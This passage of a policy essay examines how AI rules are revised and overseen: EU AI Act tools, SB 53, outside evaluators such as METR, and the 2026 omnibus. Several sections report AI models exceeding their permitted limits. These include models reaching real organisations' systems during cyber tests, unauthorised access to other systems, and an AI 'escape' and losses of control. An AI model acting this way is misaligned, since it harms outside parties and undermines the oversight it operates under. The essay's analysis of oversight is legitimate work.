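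Sacks has a point about motive, since compliance burdens smaller developers. But Anthropic's request is consistent with its reason for dropping the pause. If a company will wait only when its competitors do, someone has to make the competitors wait, and a voluntary framework gives nobody that power.

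## How failing rules are noticed and revised

If governments adopted the binding rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for, someone would still have to notice when a rule no longer covered its risk, and then change it. Congress failed to change the 180-day rule for stored email even after almost everyone agreed that it made no sense. California had trouble noticing the problem with its rule, because SB 53 included no means of detecting that leading models had fallen below its compute threshold.

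### What regulators can see for themselves

Anyone can test a model once a company sells access to it. Before that, and for models that stay in-house, outsiders depend on what the developer tells them. A victim may notice an intrusion, but usually only the developer's logs show which model was responsible and what it was trying to do.

Europe's AI Office now has the power to demand documents and test models, but it needs staff to do so. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported days before these powers took effect that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff. If the unit stayed that size, Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 would mean roughly three to nine models above 10^25 FLOP per employee. Most of these models would need only a quick look, but a serious test of a capable agent can take several people weeks.

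Public bodies that run their own tests can find problems that paperwork would not reveal. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard practice, so its own procedure was partly to blame. It has since ended that practice and published a report on the incident.

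Sometimes the company itself doesn't know that a rule has failed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

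A commentary on the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to a similar lapse. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. It then judged that the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had thought.

A company with a duty to report incidents can report only those it has found. In the January case, staff found the missing transcripts because they had to show records to an outsider. This modestly supports using outside assessors, even those with no power to give orders.

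### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic acted on Amodei's promise and brought six METR employees into its offices. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

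Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI says the four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but that it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

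SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit.

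The point about authority is correct. Anthropic likens the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for the state and has a legal right to be there, so a bank that dislikes a finding cannot end the examination. The point about independence is harder to judge, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once but agreed with the company's overall conclusion each time.

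Access to a model doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. She added that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An assessor who examines only the model could therefore miss much of what an agent built on it can do.

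Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law that guaranteed all three would answer much of Gyges's objection.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Three reviews show what outsiders can learn with different amounts of access. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

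The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

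A "low risk" finding that rests on a model's limited ability is more worrying than it sounds, because that argument weakens with every stronger model. A regulator that recorded only the verdict could keep relying on it after the reason for it no longer held.

METR had much more access for the November review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received internal training data, scores for unreleased models, and the dates when most employees could start using each model. It worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

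Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, the threshold in its policy. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

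The measurement is too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers of the public report could have concluded that the threshold was some way off, but the private report would have shown them that nobody could tell whether it was. Anthropic's redactions still left the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

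The November review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it covered. That is fast for an outside assessment, but Anthropic had stronger models by then.

### Who can revise a rule, and how long it takes

Officials who notice a problem have several ways to fix it.

| Instrument | Who acts | Time needed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The Commission alone | Months | Used several times since 2025 |
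| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | At least three months after adoption, in most cases | Compute threshold unchanged as of July 2026 |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and the AI Office | Just over nine months for the first one | In use since 2025 |
| California's annual recommendations | A state department advises, and the legislature decides | Up to a year, plus the time to pass a bill | First set due by 1 January 2027 |
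| Sunset clause | Nobody, unless the legislature renews the law | A date fixed in advance | In neither the AI Act nor SB 53 |
| Full amendment | The Commission proposes, then Parliament and the Council agree | About seven months in 2025–26 | The omnibus |
| China's narrow rules | The internet regulator, with several ministries | Four months for the 2023 rules, from draft to force | Four sets in force by late 2025 |

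Among the EU's tools for revising failing rules, guidelines have the best record. The Commission used them to set a rule of thumb for general-purpose models and to extend incident reporting to cybersecurity breaches that the AI Act's definition did not cover. But companies can dispute guidelines in court, and a later Commission can easily withdraw them.

Delegated acts bind everyone, but they are slower. After the Commission adopts one, Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission could use a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold, but had not done so by July 2026. This need not be a failure, because the threshold still covered many leading models and the Commission could designate others.

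A code of practice can go into much more detail than a law, because people who test models help write it. Drafting the first one lasted from September 2024 to July 2025, two months past the legal deadline. The Commission has since published its interpretation of one commitment, which adds detail without a new round of drafting. Companies choose whether to sign, so they would have to be persuaded again to accept a stricter second edition.

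California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop to keep the law from falling behind. The recommendations concern the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which Anthropic's disclosure puts in question. But the department can only advise, and its first recommendations are not due until January 2027. The July incident has already led the governor to order a separate set of proposals.

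A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which would make many quiet failures visible. It can also end a rule that still works. American standards for protecting dangerous chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but the Senate left for its summer break without doing the same. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites, although hardly anyone in Congress had argued that the danger was over.

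China has mostly written a new rule for each new kind of AI service. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content in January 2023. Regulators had finished the deepfake rules days before ChatGPT appeared. They published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, softened them after complaints, and put them into force on 15 August 2023. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in 2025. The later rules on generated content reused the algorithm registry created by the 2022 rules, so officials did not have to build a new system each time.

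China's 2023 measures were the fastest binding response to ChatGPT by any large government, largely because Chinese regulators need no parliamentary majority and have little to fear from courts. The rules mainly control what the public sees. Writing narrow rules quickly works best for products that regulators can see, and the measures exempt services that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a dangerous model that stays inside a laboratory.

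American federal agencies make rules slowly. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, cite a government study of 16 rules that took about four years on average to make, ranging from one year to nearly 14. Companies can slow the process further by flooding an agency with comments or preparing a lawsuit. Cohen and colleagues want agencies to be able to make rules in short, repeated rounds and to run trials in which officials adjust the requirements as they learn.

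#### What a yearly review misses

METR's November 2026 update found that the time horizon of AI models on its tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Between one yearly review and the next, it would therefore grow by a factor of:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

A reviewer who had last seen models with a horizon of 27 hours would return to find a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If reviews took place every six months, the horizon would grow about threefold between them. Over seven months, the time the omnibus took, it would grow just under fourfold.

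The calculation shows that a test chosen at one review will probably be too easy by the next. The horizon measures difficulty, not harm, so the calculation does not show that models become ten times more dangerous in a year. It also does not show that every rule needs changing that often, since a ban on fake nudes, for example, does not depend on how many hours of programming a model can do.

The trend also may not last. If it did, the same formula would have task length growing by a factor of about 10,000 over the four years an American rule takes on average, to tasks that would take one person more than a century. That estimate is too unreliable to plan on, but it suggests that an agency that starts a four-year procedure today cannot know what it will be regulating at the end.

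### The omnibus of 2026

The omnibus is the best test so far of how the EU revises its AI law. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project, calls it the first major revision to the Act's implementation. The omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as machinery, by a year, to August 2028. It also simplified some duties for smaller organisations and added the ban on nudification apps.

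The Commission wanted the delay because European standards bodies were late in translating general duties, such as adequate human oversight, into steps that a company could follow and an inspector could check. Some member states had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. A small company would have had to guess what compliance meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong.

There was also a political reason. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, called for a pause because he thought the EU was regulating without understanding the drawbacks. Supporters of the omnibus spoke of simplification and competitiveness.

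Critics attacked the omnibus from opposite sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. Digital rights groups described the wider package, which included the omnibus, as a retreat from promised protections. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, confirms that the duties on risk management, data and human oversight will be the same when they apply.

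Both criticisms have merit. A 16-month delay won't lighten duties that are too heavy, and if the duties are right, applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool in the meantime lose the protection they were due. The delay should also leave more systems exempt after it ends, because the Act generally spares high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

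The delay also makes the law harder to improve. By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the Commission proposed the high-risk duties, and no company will yet have had to comply with them. Until then there can be no inspection reports, fines or court cases to show which duties work, so a lack of recorded failures is not evidence that they do.

The omnibus passed quickly because businesses faced a deadline, and the same urgency helped the ban on nudification apps pass. Unprotected job applicants have no similar deadline to point legislators to.

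#### Experts on whether the Act will last

*Governing rapid technological change* reports a two-round survey. Its organisers invited 203 specialists in mid-2024, and 29 responded. No view on whether the Act's risk-based approach was future-proof came near the 60 percent agreement that the organisers required for even a low level of consensus.

The respondents agreed more on what the Act's durability depends on, and thought implementation and enforcement would matter more than its scope or technical details. The organisers, writing after the Commission had proposed the omnibus, suggest that the Act's durability is "arguably already wavering" because of deregulation rather than as an immediate result of new technology.

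The sample was small and included only two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second. People who study or make AI policy may also overrate the importance of officials. Still, the omnibus fits the respondents' view fairly well, because the standards and authorities needed to apply the high-risk duties were not ready, although the duties themselves had not become outdated.

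### Triggers that force a revision

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks the EU should stop relying on politicians to decide when to revisit its digital laws. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, he scored eight of these laws on fourteen criteria for adaptability. About three quarters require someone to collect data on the law's effects. But six of the eight let officials skip a review if they consider it unnecessary, and in all eight only the Commission can start a revision. The AI Act allows the Commission to propose changes in response to technological breakthroughs but does not require it to.

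Schrepel proposes keeping principles and rights in the main law and moving technical thresholds to texts that officials can change quickly. Regulators would continuously receive machine-readable data. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could all start a review once the evidence crossed a set line. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, also by Schrepel, gives the number of reported incidents and the cost of compliance for small companies as examples of where such a line could be set.

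Giving more people the right to start a review seems clearly useful. The nudification ban might have come earlier if a national authority that received complaints from victims could have forced the Commission to respond. The numerical triggers are more doubtful, because a trigger fails if the definition it relies on is faulty. If SB 53 had required a revision after five critical safety incidents in a year, the July escape would not have counted toward the five, because California decided that it did not meet the law's definition.

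A law with both example triggers could also end up being loosened regularly but almost never tightened. Small companies know what compliance costs them and have good reason to report a high figure. Companies that suffer incidents have reasons to report few, and the people harmed may not know that AI was involved. Triggers that outsiders can measure would be safer. For instance, a legislature could require a review of a compute threshold as soon as an exempt model matched the test scores of the models the law was written to cover.

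The usual objection to automatic changes is that they reduce legal certainty. In the omnibus, the Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the new dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, largely so that companies could plan. Legislators who rejected a floating start date are unlikely to accept duties that change automatically. A trigger that forces a public review and leaves any change to a vote avoids most of this problem, but takes longer.

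Schrepel wrongly states that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act's list but not remove them, an error that matters for the charge that the Act is rigid. Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the general level of protection.

### Building capacity before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should put most of their effort into strengthening regulators and much less into writing rules. They start from the possibility that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years. Nobody knows what dangers that would bring, so detailed rules written now would probably be wrong. But recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits for certainty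 will not be ready.

They propose avoiding heavy regulation for now and spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They want companies to report to government on their most advanced models, auditors to check the companies' safety plans, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They say that complying with an abandoned federal reporting rule meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth the public money.

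They also want agencies to define which models a law covers. Their example is SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold.

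The events of 2026 support the part of Winter and Bullock's argument about information. California's investigators learned of dozens of undisclosed losses of control only after a subpoena, and the AI Office began enforcement with an evaluation unit smaller than many start-ups. The part about agencies holds only for an agency with a short procedure for revising rules, like the one Cohen and colleagues propose. If an American agency needs four years to change a definition, a legislature may be faster.

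Waiting also has a drawback that the essay underrates. While governments hold back and prepare, companies build products, hire lobbyists and gain customers who would suffer from a strict rule, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Some options disappear unless a government uses them early, as the EU did with general-purpose models.

In their April 2026 essay, published three months before the escape at OpenAI, Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough. They do not say exactly what evidence should end the waiting, though a strategy of keeping options open needs to specify this more than most strategies do.

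#### Democratic control and capture

Every proposal for faster revision moves power from legislatures to officials. Winter and Bullock concede that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are, and that letting agencies decide questions of great economic importance can be unconstitutional in the United States. Similarly, in the EU, the Commission may change only the non-essential parts of a law by delegated act. Winter and Bullock would give agencies narrow powers under close political supervision.

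A legislature could do this by setting a range, for example by letting an agency place a compute threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and requiring a new law for anything outside those limits. Companies would know the strictest rule they could face, and elected politicians would have approved it. The agency could then respond within months to a disclosure like Anthropic's.

Capture is harder to prevent, because the officials who revise technical rules get most of the information they need from the companies they regulate. Cohen and colleagues note that regulators give disproportionate attention to comments from industry, which tend to advise caution. An agency under such pressure can leave a threshold unchanged until the technology has moved past it, without ever making a decision that a journalist could report or a court could review. A law requiring the agency to publish its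 reasons whenever it keeps a threshold unchanged would at least give critics something to challenge.
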